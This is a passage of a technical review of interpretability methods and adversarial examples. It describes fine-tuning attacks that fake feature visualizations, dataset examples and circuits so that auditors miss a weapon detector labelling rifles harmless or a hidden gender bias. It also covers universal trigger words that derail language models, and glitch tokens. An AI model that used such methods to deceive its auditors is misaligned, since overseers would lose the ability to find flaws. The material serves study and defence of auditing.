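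With two inputs, even linear units can be indistinguishable by their maxima and minima. For example, if both inputs are between 0 and 1, 0.9x₁ + 0.1(1 − x₂) and 0.1x₁ + 0.9(1 − x₂) both have a maximum of 1 at (1, 0) and a minimum of 0 at (0, 1). But the first depends mostly on x₁ and the second mostly on x₂, so at (1, 1) their activations are 0.9 and 0.1. A prior can help if the inputs have no bounds. A squared-length penalty then makes the optimum proportional to the weights, as in the earlier example of a linear unit, so the two units get different optimized inputs. Geirhos and colleagues mention this exception.

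The worst-case theorem proves that a misleading partner f′ exists for every f, but not that training often produces one. It also guarantees a large error at only one input, which may be an image that nobody would ever show the network. Geirhos and colleagues answer that their counterexamples are very simple functions, so there is no obvious reason why training should avoid them. They leave open how often training produces such functions, because answering that would require knowing which functions training tends to find.

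The experiments with people suggest that observers can often interpret visualizations of GoogLeNet's units correctly. Geirhos and colleagues argue that this doesn't contradict the theorem, because an observer's habits of interpretation can suit some functions and fail on others, and nobody can tell in advance whether they will suit a given unit. They are right, but success on randomly chosen channels is still evidence about what training usually produces, at least for the photographs with the most extreme activations.

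They also tested a prediction of the theory that simpler functions should be easier to interpret. For 84 GoogLeNet units, they started from highly activating photographs and measured how much the gradient changed direction during the first steps of the search. People predicted activations better for units whose gradient changed direction less (a rank correlation of −0.36). Their accuracy was unrelated to a second measure, how far the whole search strayed from a straight line (0.02), so support for the prediction is weak.

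The theorem is not a reason to prefer dataset examples to optimized images, because two functions can have the same top ten photographs and still differ on other inputs. Geirhos and colleagues note that their results extend to this case.

### Faking an optimized image by fine-tuning

Anyone who examines the network's layers can easily find a fooling circuit, particularly in a standard architecture such as ResNet-50. The attack in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, 2024) avoids this weakness. It uses further training to change only the values of existing weights, so the architecture stays the same.

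The attacker needs to know roughly where searches begin, for example with noise of a certain strength. The attack reshapes the unit's activation in a "tunnel" of inputs that leads from this starting region to a chosen target image. If q is the current image in the coordinates of the search and t is the target, the activation inside the tunnel should be

C − (γ/2)‖t − q‖²,

with constants C and γ > 0. Its gradient, γ(t − q), points straight at the target. Each step of size η covers a fraction ηγ of the remaining distance. If that fraction is 0.1, only about 0.5 percent of the distance is left after 50 steps. The fine-tuning also penalizes changes in the layer's activations on real images, which lie outside the tunnel. The result is an optimizer artifact that somebody put there on purpose.

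The proof covers only plain gradient ascent, but the attack also worked on searches that used random transformations. Bareeva and colleagues changed the "wolf spider" output of a ResNet-50 so that its visualization resembled a photograph of a Dalmatian with a tennis ball. The optimized image showed the dog's eyes, its fur pattern and the green of the ball, but not the photograph's layout. The network's accuracy fell from 76.13 to 75.13 percent, and the altered output still separated wolf spiders from other images almost perfectly. The attack does less damage to large networks. Among 16 versions of a small classifier, it lowered accuracy by 30 to 51 points in the narrowest and by only 2 to 5 points in the widest.

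In a second example, Bareeva and colleagues built a weapon detector on CLIP and trained it to label assault rifles as harmless. They then altered the internal feature for assault rifles so that its visualization showed a penguin. The feature still detected assault rifles as well as before, and the detector still labeled all of them harmless. An auditor who interprets features only by their visualizations would see that a penguin feature counts against "weapon" and find nothing wrong. The alteration also made the feature slightly better than chance at recognizing penguins.

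As a defence, Bareeva and colleagues propose checking which dataset images activate a feature most. The top 100 images for the rifle feature were largely the same before and after the attack, and none showed a penguin. The overlap was smaller for the wolf spider unit, and the Dalmatian image activated it most, but the rest still indicated that the unit detects spiders. The defence works only if the auditor's images include what the feature really detects, such as rifles for the rifle feature.

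An auditor could also defend against this attack by starting searches from unusual places and keeping the choice secret, because the tunnel begins where the attacker expects searches to begin. The attacker could respond by widening the tunnel, but this would probably reduce accuracy somewhat.

### Faking the dataset examples as well

Fine-tuning can also change which dataset examples activate a network's units most, as *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues, 2023) showed with AlexNet. One attack lowers the activations of a unit's current top images. Another raises the activations of a chosen set, such as goldfish images, until they appear among the top images of many units in a layer. Both reduce accuracy by less than half a point, even when applied to a whole layer.

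The optimized images hardly changed. One unit's optimized image still suggested cats, although most of its top photographs were now goldfish. A mismatch between a unit's optimized image and its top photographs is therefore a warning sign, whichever of them is false. Photographs that activate the unit less strongly can help too. After the goldfish attack, the old and new rankings of images still had an average correlation of about 0.65, so photographs from below the very top would still have shown much of what the units did before.

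The same paper used fine-tuning to hide a bias. In ImageNet photographs of baseball players, AlexNet recognized people of one gender as players more often than people of the other, by 76.9 percentage points. After fine-tuning, the top images of many units that respond to people had a more even mix of genders, but the gap was still 73.1 points. Someone who looked only at the units' top images would have thought the network had become fairer.

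In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) faked both a unit's optimized image and the photographs that activate it most. Their attack, ProxPulse, raises the lowest activations in a small region around a target image, so that the whole region activates the unit strongly. When applied to AlexNet's last convolutional layer, it gave most channels the same optimized image and the same top photographs, so comparing the two would not have exposed the attack. Accuracy fell by about half a percentage point, to 56.0 percent.

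ProxPulse may change more than the explanation. In the layer below, the new and old rankings of photographs had a correlation of −0.28, so those channels did respond differently. A visualization that shows the new behaviour would then be accurate. Bareeva and colleagues raise this objection. When they ran ProxPulse on the wolf spider unit, accuracy dropped to 69.0 percent or lower and the visualization came no closer to the Dalmatian. Their comparison used their own target and setup, which may favour their method.

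ProxPulse faked a unit's visualization but left much of its circuit intact. A circuit here is the part of the network that contributes most to a given unit, found by removing the weights that have little influence on it. At least half of the most important channels in each earlier layer stayed the same after the attack. When the researchers kept only 30 percent of the parameters and visualized the unit again, the fake pattern disappeared and the original one returned.

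Nanfack and colleagues then designed a second attack, CircuitBreaker, against this check. It adds a penalty that lowers the ranking of the channels that used to matter most, while keeping the unit's own visualization and responses similar. The circuit then appears to consist of different channels, though the network's accuracy stays nearly the same. The attack becomes harder when it must change several circuits at once. They offer no defence against it and call for work on one.

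### What an outside auditor can rely on

Some researchers have recommended feature visualization for auditing. Geirhos and colleagues reject this for auditors who did not train the network, such as regulators. For other uses, they advise treating visualizations as a source of hypotheses, combining them with dataset examples, and running the path check on new methods. They also warn that combining visualizations with dataset examples can fail, because dataset examples can be attacked too.

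The attacks assume that the auditor uses a known method with known settings. An auditor who can visualize a unit has access to the network's weights, so they can also inspect the architecture for added parts, vary the starting points and stopping rules, prune the network, and compare photographs from the unit's whole range of activations. No single check catches every attack described here, but defeating all the checks at once is harder, and no published attack has done so.

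The auditor can also test the network directly. The altered weapon detector labelled every assault rifle as harmless, and a few rifle photographs would have revealed this without any visualization. But interpretability methods matter most, and faked visualizations do the most harm, when nobody thinks to test for a flaw. An accurate visualization of the rifle feature could have prompted the auditor to test the detector on rifles.

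Access to the network's internals is still valuable. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trained small networks to detect whether a model's answers really belonged to their stated inputs. These detectors did no better than chance when they had only the model's yes-or-no answers, however much data or computing power was available. Adding the model's raw output score raised the average detection score (0.5 for chance, 1 for perfect) by 0.08, and adding its hidden layers raised it by about another 0.11. However, the experiment tested a different kind of manipulation, and its detectors learned directly from the activations, so nobody had to interpret a picture.

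## Adversarial images as evidence about the dataset

Nobody needs to tamper with a classifier to get a misleading optimized image out of it. If gradient ascent starts from a photograph of a dog, raises the score for "airplane" and stops before the picture has visibly changed, an ordinary classifier will nearly always answer "airplane", while a person still sees the dog. More exactly, an adversarial image for a photograph x is an image x′ that the classifier puts in a different class, with

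‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where ε is so small that people hardly notice the change. The change itself, δ = x′ − x, is the perturbation. The usual search, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes gradient steps and pulls the image back whenever it gets further than ε from the photograph.

Adversarial perturbations are optimized without an imposed prior and look like faint noise. Olah and colleagues linked the noise in unregularized feature visualizations to adversarial examples. If this noise reflects regularities in the training data, image regularizers remove part of what the network learned, whereas they remove only a nuisance if the noise is an accident of one network.

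### A network trained only on mislabelled images

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that perturbations often do reflect the data. They call any function f of the image a feature. With two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and f scaled to have mean zero, a feature is useful if E[y·f(x)] is positive. It is robust if it stays useful under the worst small perturbation:

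E[min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y·f(x + δ)] > 0.

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this condition. For example, an image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, has 3,072 colour values. Suppose each value, on a scale from 0 to 1, is on average 0.004 above some baseline in cats and 0.004 below it in dogs, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.1. Nobody could see this difference, but the sum of all the values would separate the two classes with 98.7 percent accuracy. Lowering every value by 0.008, a perturbation of length 0.44, would then make the sum classify nearly every cat as a dog.

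To find out whether real perturbations contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues ran the following experiment:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the normal training set.
2. Choose a target class for each training photograph, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as "frog" for every dog.
3. Perturb the photograph until the classifier assigns it to the target class, and relabel it with that class.
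4. Train a new network on the relabelled images only, and test it on unmodified photographs with their true labels.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10, percent | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed, fixed targets | 43.7 | 64.4 |

(Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet with broader classes. Guessing would give 10 percent on CIFAR-10.)

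With fixed targets, a network that learned from the visible content of the images would label the dogs in the test set as frogs. Since the new network classified 43.7 percent of the test photographs correctly, it must have learned patterns in the perturbations that also occur in real photographs of frogs. Perturbations that only exploited quirks of the first classifier would not have helped the new network recognize real frogs.

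Data patterns would also explain why an adversarial image made for one network often fools another, which is called transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the images with fixed targets. The better an architecture learned from those images, the more often the first classifier's adversarial images fooled ordinary networks of that architecture.

They also tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. For each training photograph, they took an unrelated photograph and altered it to produce the same activations as the training photograph in the last hidden layer of a network trained to resist perturbations. Ordinary training on these altered images gave a classifier that had good accuracy and was much harder to fool. When they matched the activations of an ordinary network instead, the new classifier was accurate but had almost no resistance to perturbations.

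Ilyas and colleagues conclude that priors which make explanations readable hide patterns that the network uses, a claim similar to one made in research on unreadable prompts for language models. However, their experiment used perturbed photographs, so it did not test whether the noise in a feature visualization that starts from random pixels contains the same patterns.

### Perturbations that fool only one network

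In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of six comments on the paper published in *Distill*, Goh (2019) pointed out that the perturbations can also contain faint traces of robust features. For example, a feature might be 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and perturbations might be able to change it by 0.1. Random relabelling removes the feature's correlation with the label, but each perturbation pushes it slightly towards the new label, which restores a weak correlation. A linear classifier restricted to ten robust features and trained on the random-target images classified 23.5 percent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. (Goh compares this with 88 percent, but that is the result for Restricted ImageNet.) The same method gave 6.81 percent on the fixed-target images, which is below chance. The 43.7 percent accuracy from the fixed-target images is therefore cleaner evidence for non-robust features than the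 63.3 percent from the random-target images, although it is lower.

Eric Wallace suggested that the new network might be copying the first classifier. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) replies that the new network can have a different architecture, so it cannot be copying weights. It can only be copying features, and those features must be predictive on real photographs for the new network to classify them correctly.

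Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that do not carry useful features. He trained ten further networks f₁, …, f₁₀ for the same task and searched for an image x′ that minimizes

L(f, x′, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, y),

where L is the classification loss, f the network under attack, t the target class and y the true class. The resulting image fools f, while the other ten still classify it correctly. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 with a fixed rule. In the table, "shifted labels" are the wrong labels that the rule gives to what people see in the picture.

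| Perturbation | Fools a newly trained network, percent | Accuracy on true labels, percent | Accuracy on shifted labels, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, limited total length | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran's, limited total length | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |
| PGD, limited change per value | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's, limited change per value | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |

Both methods fooled the original network more than 98 percent of the time, but a new network trained on Nakkiran's images learned almost nothing about the true classes. This may be partly because the second term of his objective rewards adding patterns of the true class. Those patterns then appear under the shifted label and make the wrong rule easier to learn.

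He also made a dataset with no non-robust features, by any reasonable definition. It contains all-black and all-white images with a little pixel noise, and 10 percent of the labels are wrong. After a ResNet18 had fitted 10,000 of these images almost perfectly, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to change its answer for nearly every test image. A simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9. Training for only one pass through the data gave a robust network, so the weakness came from fitting the wrong labels.

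In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues say they claim only that some adversarial images come from useful features, so removing bugs from networks will not make adversarial images disappear. They add that Nakkiran's perturbations do not transfer between networks and that new networks do not learn from them, as they would expect if transfer depends on shared features. An adversarial image that fools only one network is therefore weak evidence about the dataset. Testing the image on other, independently trained networks is an easy way to check this.

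### Superposition as a cause

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause in the way networks store features. Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. If feature i has activation aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, reading feature j from the layer's activations h gives

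vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over all i ≠ j.

Features that overlap with a target feature interfere with it. This interference stays small on ordinary inputs, which activate few features at once, but an attacker can make many small contributions add up. Suppose a layer has 100 dimensions, and 900 other features each overlap with the target by 0.1 or −0.1, which is typical of random directions in 100 dimensions. Changing each of them by 0.03, up or down as needed, moves the target by 2.7. Together these changes have a length of 0.9, and a change of that length in the target feature alone would move it by only 0.9. The perturbation would look like noise, because the 900 features need not have anything in common except their overlap with the target.

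*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that small networks become more vulnerable to adversarial attacks as they store more features per dimension, but it drew no firm conclusion about how much this explains adversarial vulnerability in practice. Gorton and Lewis repeated the test with stronger attacks on networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Vulnerability again rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where pairs of features shared a dimension, pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs, reduced the number of features per dimension.

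Superposition could not be controlled directly in a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, so versions with different amounts of adversarial training were compared. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions better, which the paper interprets as a sign of less superposition. PGD images activated an average of 351 autoencoder features in the last stage, compared with 126 for unmodified images, but images from a simpler one-step attack activated only 128.

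Another possible explanation for the autoencoder result is that adversarial training makes the network drop non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues would expect, which leaves it fewer features to store and so reduces superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) tested this in the same kind of small network, with 30 strong and 70 weak features. Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak features in every setting, while ordinary training kept all 100 in two of the four settings. But the experiment's design made this outcome nearly inevitable, since the attacks could change an input by about 1 in total and a weak feature never exceeded 0.2.

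Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, show that superposition can be enough on its own. In their artificial task, each input value counts as evidence for one class, so they could recompute the true class after every attack. The classifier had to pass this evidence through a narrow layer. For an attack from class s to class t, the best perturbation is

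δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_t − w_s),

where W maps the input to the narrow layer and w_s and w_t are the directions that the network uses to read the two classes. The perturbations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial image.

Gorton and Lewis found that how often attacks transfer between networks depends on correlations in the data. With independent inputs, networks arranged their features differently in each training run, and only 5 percent of attacks transferred. When correlations linked all the classes, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98 percent transferred. An adversarial image that transfers can therefore carry indirect information about the dataset, by reflecting which features tend to occur together. This does not explain why a network trained on relabelled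 images recognizes real photographs. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain mixtures of useful features, but they did not test this.

### Classifiers trained to resist perturbation

Adversarial training chooses the weights θ that minimize the loss on the worst image near each training photograph:

min over θ of E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y)].

Plain gradient ascent on a robust classifier produces recognizable objects. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) generated pictures of ImageNet classes this way, with no regularizer or generator. They measured the Inception Score, which is high when a standard classifier confidently recognizes varied images. Their pictures scored 259, while those from BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, scored 233. Their FID, where lower is better, was much worse (36.0 against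 7.4). Santurkar and colleagues attribute the high Inception Score to the pictures being essentially adversarial images, which transfer to the network that computes the score and raise its confidence.

Ilyas and colleagues worked out by hand a case that helps to explain the recognizable pictures. Two classes have Gaussian inputs with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The best ordinary classifier gives the inputs the weights Σ⁻¹μ, a filter in the sense of Haufe and colleagues. Adversarial training in effect replaces Σ with

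Σᵣ = ½Σ + I/λ + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²),

where I is the identity matrix and λ falls as the attacks in training get stronger. Take two inputs with variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and let μ = (1, 0). The ordinary weights are proportional to (1, −0.9), and the robust weights at λ = 1 to (1, −0.45). The smaller λ gets, the closer the weights come to μ, which is the pattern. Gradient ascent on a linear classifier moves the input along the weights, so on a robust one it adds something close to the difference between the class averages. For deep networks, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, give a related explanation. If a network resists changes that lead away from natural images more than changes that lead from one natural image to another, its gradient lies approximately along the latter.

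Adversarial training thus moves much of the prior from the search into the network. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a prior on which features a network may learn. Moving the prior changes what the picture is evidence of. In the earlier two-input example, the correlated prior made the picture show a pattern while the network kept using a filter. A robust network's weights are closer to the pattern, so the picture can be faithful to that network. The picture is weak evidence about an ordinary network with the same architecture, which may rely on non-robust features. The readable pictures also come with lower accuracy, since the robust network behind the ImageNet images was only 45 percent accurate.

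The search still used some prior information about images, because Santurkar and colleagues drew each starting image from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of real photographs of the class. This supplies typical colours and a rough layout. But such a start is not essential. Engstrom and colleagues maximized hidden units of a robust ResNet-50 starting from noise or unrelated photographs, and the same recognizable features appeared from different starting points. These features also appeared in the test photographs that activate those units most.

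The method can also expose shortcuts. When Santurkar and colleagues used one robust classifier to turn horses into zebras, the search changed the background instead of the animal, apparently because the classifier relied on backgrounds. A generator trained to produce realistic zebras might have hidden this reliance.

### Adding the same function to every logit

Santurkar and colleagues minimized the classification loss, but many class visualizations maximize the raw score of a class, also called its logit, fᵢ(x). Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that the gradient of a logit need not describe how the network tells classes apart. Take any function g(x) and add it to every logit, so that f̃ᵢ(x) = fᵢ(x) + g(x). The class probabilities do not change, because the factor e^g cancels:

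e^(fᵢ + g) / Σⱼ e^(fⱼ + g) = e^(fᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(fⱼ).

But the gradient of every logit does change:

∇f̃ᵢ(x) = ∇fᵢ(x) + ∇g(x).

Two networks can make the same predictions on every image and still have different logit gradients. For example, suppose we add g(x) = −c‖x − q‖² to every logit of a network, where q is a picture of a penguin and c is large. The predictions stay the same, but gradient ascent on any class's logit now ends near the penguin. Unlike the fooling circuit of Geirhos and colleagues, this method does not have to distinguish photographs from visualizations.

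The shift does not affect the gradient of the log-probability, ∇log pᵢ = ∇fᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ, because ∇g cancels. However, a tiny change in the loss can still change this gradient a lot. For example, adding 0.001·sin(10,000x) to the loss changes its value by at most 0.001 but can change its derivative by as much as 10.

Since logit gradients could be arbitrary, Srinivas and Fleuret ask why they look so orderly in practice. They treat e^(fᵢ(x)), up to a constant, as the joint probability of image x and class i. Bayes' rule then gives back the usual class probabilities, and if all classes are equally common,

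∇fᵢ(x) = ∇log p(x | class i).

Maximizing a logit thus finds a peak of a density model implicit in the classifier. The connection with the general objective, f(x) + λ log p(x), becomes clear when the logit is split in two:

fᵢ(x) = log p(class i | x) + log Σⱼ e^(fⱼ(x)).

The last term is the log density of the image under the implicit model, up to a constant. Maximizing a logit therefore includes a prior with λ = 1 that nobody chose and that the classification loss does not constrain. Adding g changes only this prior.

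Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that logit gradients look meaningful when the implicit density resembles the real distribution of images. To test this, they retrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. Score matching, a method for fitting densities, brought the implicit density closer to the data, and a reversed version pushed it away. They trained another network with a penalty on large gradients. They then generated images by gradient ascent on the logits and classified them with an independently trained network.

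| Training | Generated images recognized, percent | Accuracy on real images, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.47 | 78.01 |
| Reversed score matching | 16.40 | 74.87 |
| Score matching | 72.75 | 72.20 |
| Gradient penalty | 80.07 | 76.60 |

The gain with score matching and the large drop with reversed score matching fit the hypothesis, and accuracy on real images cannot explain them. But the gradient penalty, which does not explicitly fit a density, gave the most recognizable images, so smoother gradients may account for part of the effect. The ordinary network also assigned higher density to noisy images than to real ones, so it is doubtful that its implicit density models photographs well. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to explain classifiers. Their derivation supports caution because it shows that these gradients can mislead, but it does not measure how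 often ordinary training makes them misleading.

### Inputs that a network treats as equal

Adversarial images show that a network can respond strongly to changes people overlook. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, studied large changes that leave a network's activations nearly the same. They recorded the activations that a natural image causes at one stage of a network, then adjusted white noise until it caused nearly the same activations. They called the result a model metamer and accepted it only if its activations matched the original image's far better than those of random pairs of natural images match each other, and the network assigned both inputs to the same class. They used no image prior because it could hide the differences between networks and people that they wanted to measure.

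Participants sorted the metamers into 16 categories. Their accuracy fell close to chance on metamers from the latest stages of all ten standard image classifiers, although the classifiers recognized these metamers as well as the original photographs. The same happened with speech recognition networks, whose late-stage metamers sounded like noise, and with image networks trained without labels.

Other networks also mostly failed to recognize the late-stage metamers of a standard ResNet50. Nearly all of these networks were trained on the same ImageNet photographs, so if the metamers had captured a regularity of that data, many of the networks should have recognized them. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network is insensitive to some differences that other networks and people detect. This is probably why a late-stage metamer keeps much of its starting noise. The image's appearance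 is then largely an artifact of the optimizer, but the network's insensitivity to that artifact is a property of the network's mechanism.

Adversarial training made metamers easier for people and other networks to recognize, but training with random perturbations of the same size did not. Adding a smoothness penalty to the search on an ordinary AlexNet also helped, but less than adversarial training. Resistance to attack does not seem to explain the improvement, because two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, yet people recognized the metamers of one much better. That version filters out fine detail before each step that shrinks the image, which avoids the distortions that coarse sampling causes.

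## Trigger words and glitch tokens that traced back to the training data

Finding out whether an adversarial image reflects the training data takes a relabelling experiment or several independently trained networks. Text allows a more direct check, because anyone with the training data can count the words in it. In 2019, researchers found that a word changed language models' answers because the dataset linked it to one label. In 2023, they found that language models could not repeat certain strings because those strings had rarely appeared in the training data.

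### One word for every sentence pair

SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset, contains pairs of sentences. A model has to decide whether the first sentence, the premise, implies the second, the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). "A man plays a guitar on a stage", for example, entails "A man is playing music". Wallace and colleagues looked for a single word that would change a model's answer on as many pairs as possible when they put it in front of the hypothesis. They call such an input a universal trigger. The search for it minimizes an average over the whole dataset,

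minimize over t: average over x of L(ỹ, f(t; x)),

where t is the trigger, x an ordinary input, f(t; x) the model's output when t precedes x, and L(ỹ, ·) the loss for the wrong answer ỹ that the search wants. An adversarial change to one input can exploit a peculiarity of that input, but a universal trigger has to exploit something the model does with most inputs.

The gradient-guided token search used two models, ESIM and DA, which both take their word embeddings from GloVe, a public table. It did not use a third model, DA-ELMo, which computes embeddings from characters and context.

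| True label | Word added | ESIM, percent correct | DA, percent correct | DA-ELMo, percent correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.49 | 89.46 | 90.88 |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Entailment | championship | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Neutral | none | 84.62 | 79.71 | 83.04 |
| Neutral | nobody | 0.53 | 8.45 | 13.61 |
| Contradiction | none | 86.31 | 84.80 | 85.17 |
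| Contradiction | joyously | 73.31 | 70.93 | 60.67 |

DA classified 99.43 percent of the entailment pairs as contradictions when "nobody" was added to the front of the hypothesis. The word worked almost as well on DA-ELMo, so its effect does not depend on the weights or embeddings of one network. But all three models were trained on SNLI, so the transfer alone cannot show whether the cause is the dataset or something else such models have in common.

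### Comparing triggers with word counts

To find out, Wallace and colleagues computed how strongly each word in SNLI's hypotheses goes with each label, without using any model. Their measure was pointwise mutual information,

PMI(word, class) = log [p(word, class) / (p(word) p(class))].

A word's PMI with a label is zero if the word is equally common under every label. If the three labels are equally frequent and 90 percent of a word's occurrences are in contradictions, its PMI with contradiction is log(0.9 / 0.333), or about 1. Wallace and colleagues added 100 to every count so that rare words would not reach the top of the ranking by chance. With this change, a word that occurs only ten times, always in contradictions, has a PMI of 0.06 with contradiction.

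"Nobody" had a higher PMI with contradiction than any other word. All ten contradiction triggers the paper lists ranked above the 97th percentile, including "sleeping", "cats" and "aliens" as well as negations. Crowdworkers wrote SNLI's hypotheses to go with photo captions, and a quick way to contradict a caption about people doing something is to write that nobody is doing it or that the people are asleep.

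The match was poorer for entailment, where five of the ten triggers ranked below the 85th percentile, including "conspicuous" at the 22nd and "environments" at the 31st. But these triggers had little effect, lowering the models' accuracy on contradiction pairs by only 8 to 19 points on average. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models predict entailment when the two sentences share many words, an overlap that no single added word can create for every pair.

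They also ran the comparison in reverse, choosing words by their PMI and testing them as triggers. DA's accuracy on entailment pairs fell to 2.26 percent with "no", 1.45 percent with "tv" and 3.77 percent with "naked". "Tv" lowered accuracy as much as "nobody" did, even though it isn't a negation. This answers the objection that a model reacting to "nobody" may simply be reading the negation correctly.

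The reverse test connects the bias in the dataset to the models' reactions to trigger words. The word counts alone would establish only the bias, since a model could in principle learn the task without relying on it, and the triggers alone wouldn't show that the models' reactions came from the data.

### What a ban on sentiment words left over

In another task, models classified film reviews as positive or negative. Wallace and colleagues used a lexicon to exclude sentiment words from the search, because the best trigger for making a negative review look positive would presumably be a word like "amazing", which reveals nothing of interest. The search then found the three-word triggers "zoning tapping fiennes", which lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2 to 29.1 percent, and "comedy comedy blutarsky", which lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6 to 23.6 percent.

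These triggers look much stranger than "nobody", partly because sentiment words were banned. The ban works like an imposed prior, except that it excludes the most natural answers instead of favouring them. The lack of sentiment words in the triggers is therefore not evidence of how the model weighs such words. A similar ban on negations in SNLI would have removed "nobody", "nothing", "none" and "never" and left "sleeps", "cats" and "aliens", which would have looked like an oddity of the models. The paper reports no PMI ranks for the sentiment triggers, so it is unclear whether "fiennes", an actor's surname, was more common in negative reviews.

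### Triggers for questions about a paragraph

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, pairs questions with paragraphs, and a model answers by marking a span of the paragraph. Here the trigger was a string placed in front of the paragraph. It contained a fixed wrong answer, such as "new york" for all questions beginning with "where", and the search chose the words around that answer. An attack counted as successful only if the model, BiDAF, marked exactly the planted answer.

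To test whether word associations explain these triggers too, Wallace and colleagues measured which words tend to occur within four tokens of the right answer for each type of question. For each type, they built 20 random triggers from the ten highest-ranked words and kept the one that worked best on average across five models.

| Question | Planted answer alone, percent successful | With high-PMI words, percent successful | With optimized words, percent successful |
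|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Who | 13.8 | 25.5 | 48.3 |
| When | 28.6 | 29.1 | 44.0 |
| Where | 16.9 | 19.9 | 46.7 |

Some optimized words have strong associations, such as "because", which ranks first among words that precede answers to "why" questions. But "how" appears in a trigger for "who" questions, although in the dataset it never occurs just before the answer to one. High-PMI words helped clearly only with "who" questions, so simple associations explain much less here than in SNLI.

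Other tests suggest that BiDAF looks for a phrase of the right type, such as a place for "where", in surroundings that point to an answer, and often ignores the rest of the question. When Wallace and colleagues cut every question down to its first word, the triggers succeeded every time for "who", "when" and "where", and 96 percent of the time for "why". Replacing "new york" with "los angeles" in the finished trigger raised its success from 46.7 to 49.2 percent.

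Parts of the triggers were specific to the model under attack. Removing any word lowered the success rate on BiDAF. But on an ELMo-based model, a shortened trigger, "where new york where where where", worked on 51.3 percent of questions, compared with 30.7 percent for the full version. The extra words would therefore have been misleading as clues to the dataset.

### Strange tokens near the centre of embedding space

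Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) made the second discovery while developing a prompt search for GPT-2, modelled on feature visualization. The search moved through the continuous embedding space, with regularization to keep it near the embeddings of real tokens. Such a search works better if tokens with similar meanings lie close together, and they tested for this separately with k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into clusters around a set of centres. They found the strange tokens through this clustering, not through the prompt search.

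For each cluster, the researchers looked up the token nearest to the centre, expecting a typical member. Instead, the same few strings kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint" (a leading space is part of the token). Many of these were among the tokens closest to the mean of all 50,257 embeddings. Oddly, they rarely belonged to the clusters whose centres they were nearest to.

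High-dimensional geometry can explain this. Suppose the members of a cluster differ from its centre by about 0.05 in each of 768 coordinates. They are then 0.05 × √768, or about 1.4, from the centre. If the centre is 0.5 from the overall mean, a token at the mean is much closer to the centre than any member is. So one token can be the nearest to many centres, even though k-means assigns it to only one cluster.

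When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute", and for " TheNitromeFan" it answered "182". They then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat every token, and it sometimes replied with evasions or insults. They tried the tokens it failed to repeat on ChatGPT, which left 374. They judged 241 of these "merely confused", such as "bsite", which ChatGPT completed to "website". The other 133 were the strange ones, which people now call glitch tokens.

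A prompt search would probably not have revealed them so clearly. A reader of the post later searched for small changes to a paragraph that would make GPT-2 produce " SolidGoldMagikarp". The search succeeded mainly by inserting the token itself, and never when the reader penalized repetition.

### Why a vocabulary contains strings the model hardly saw

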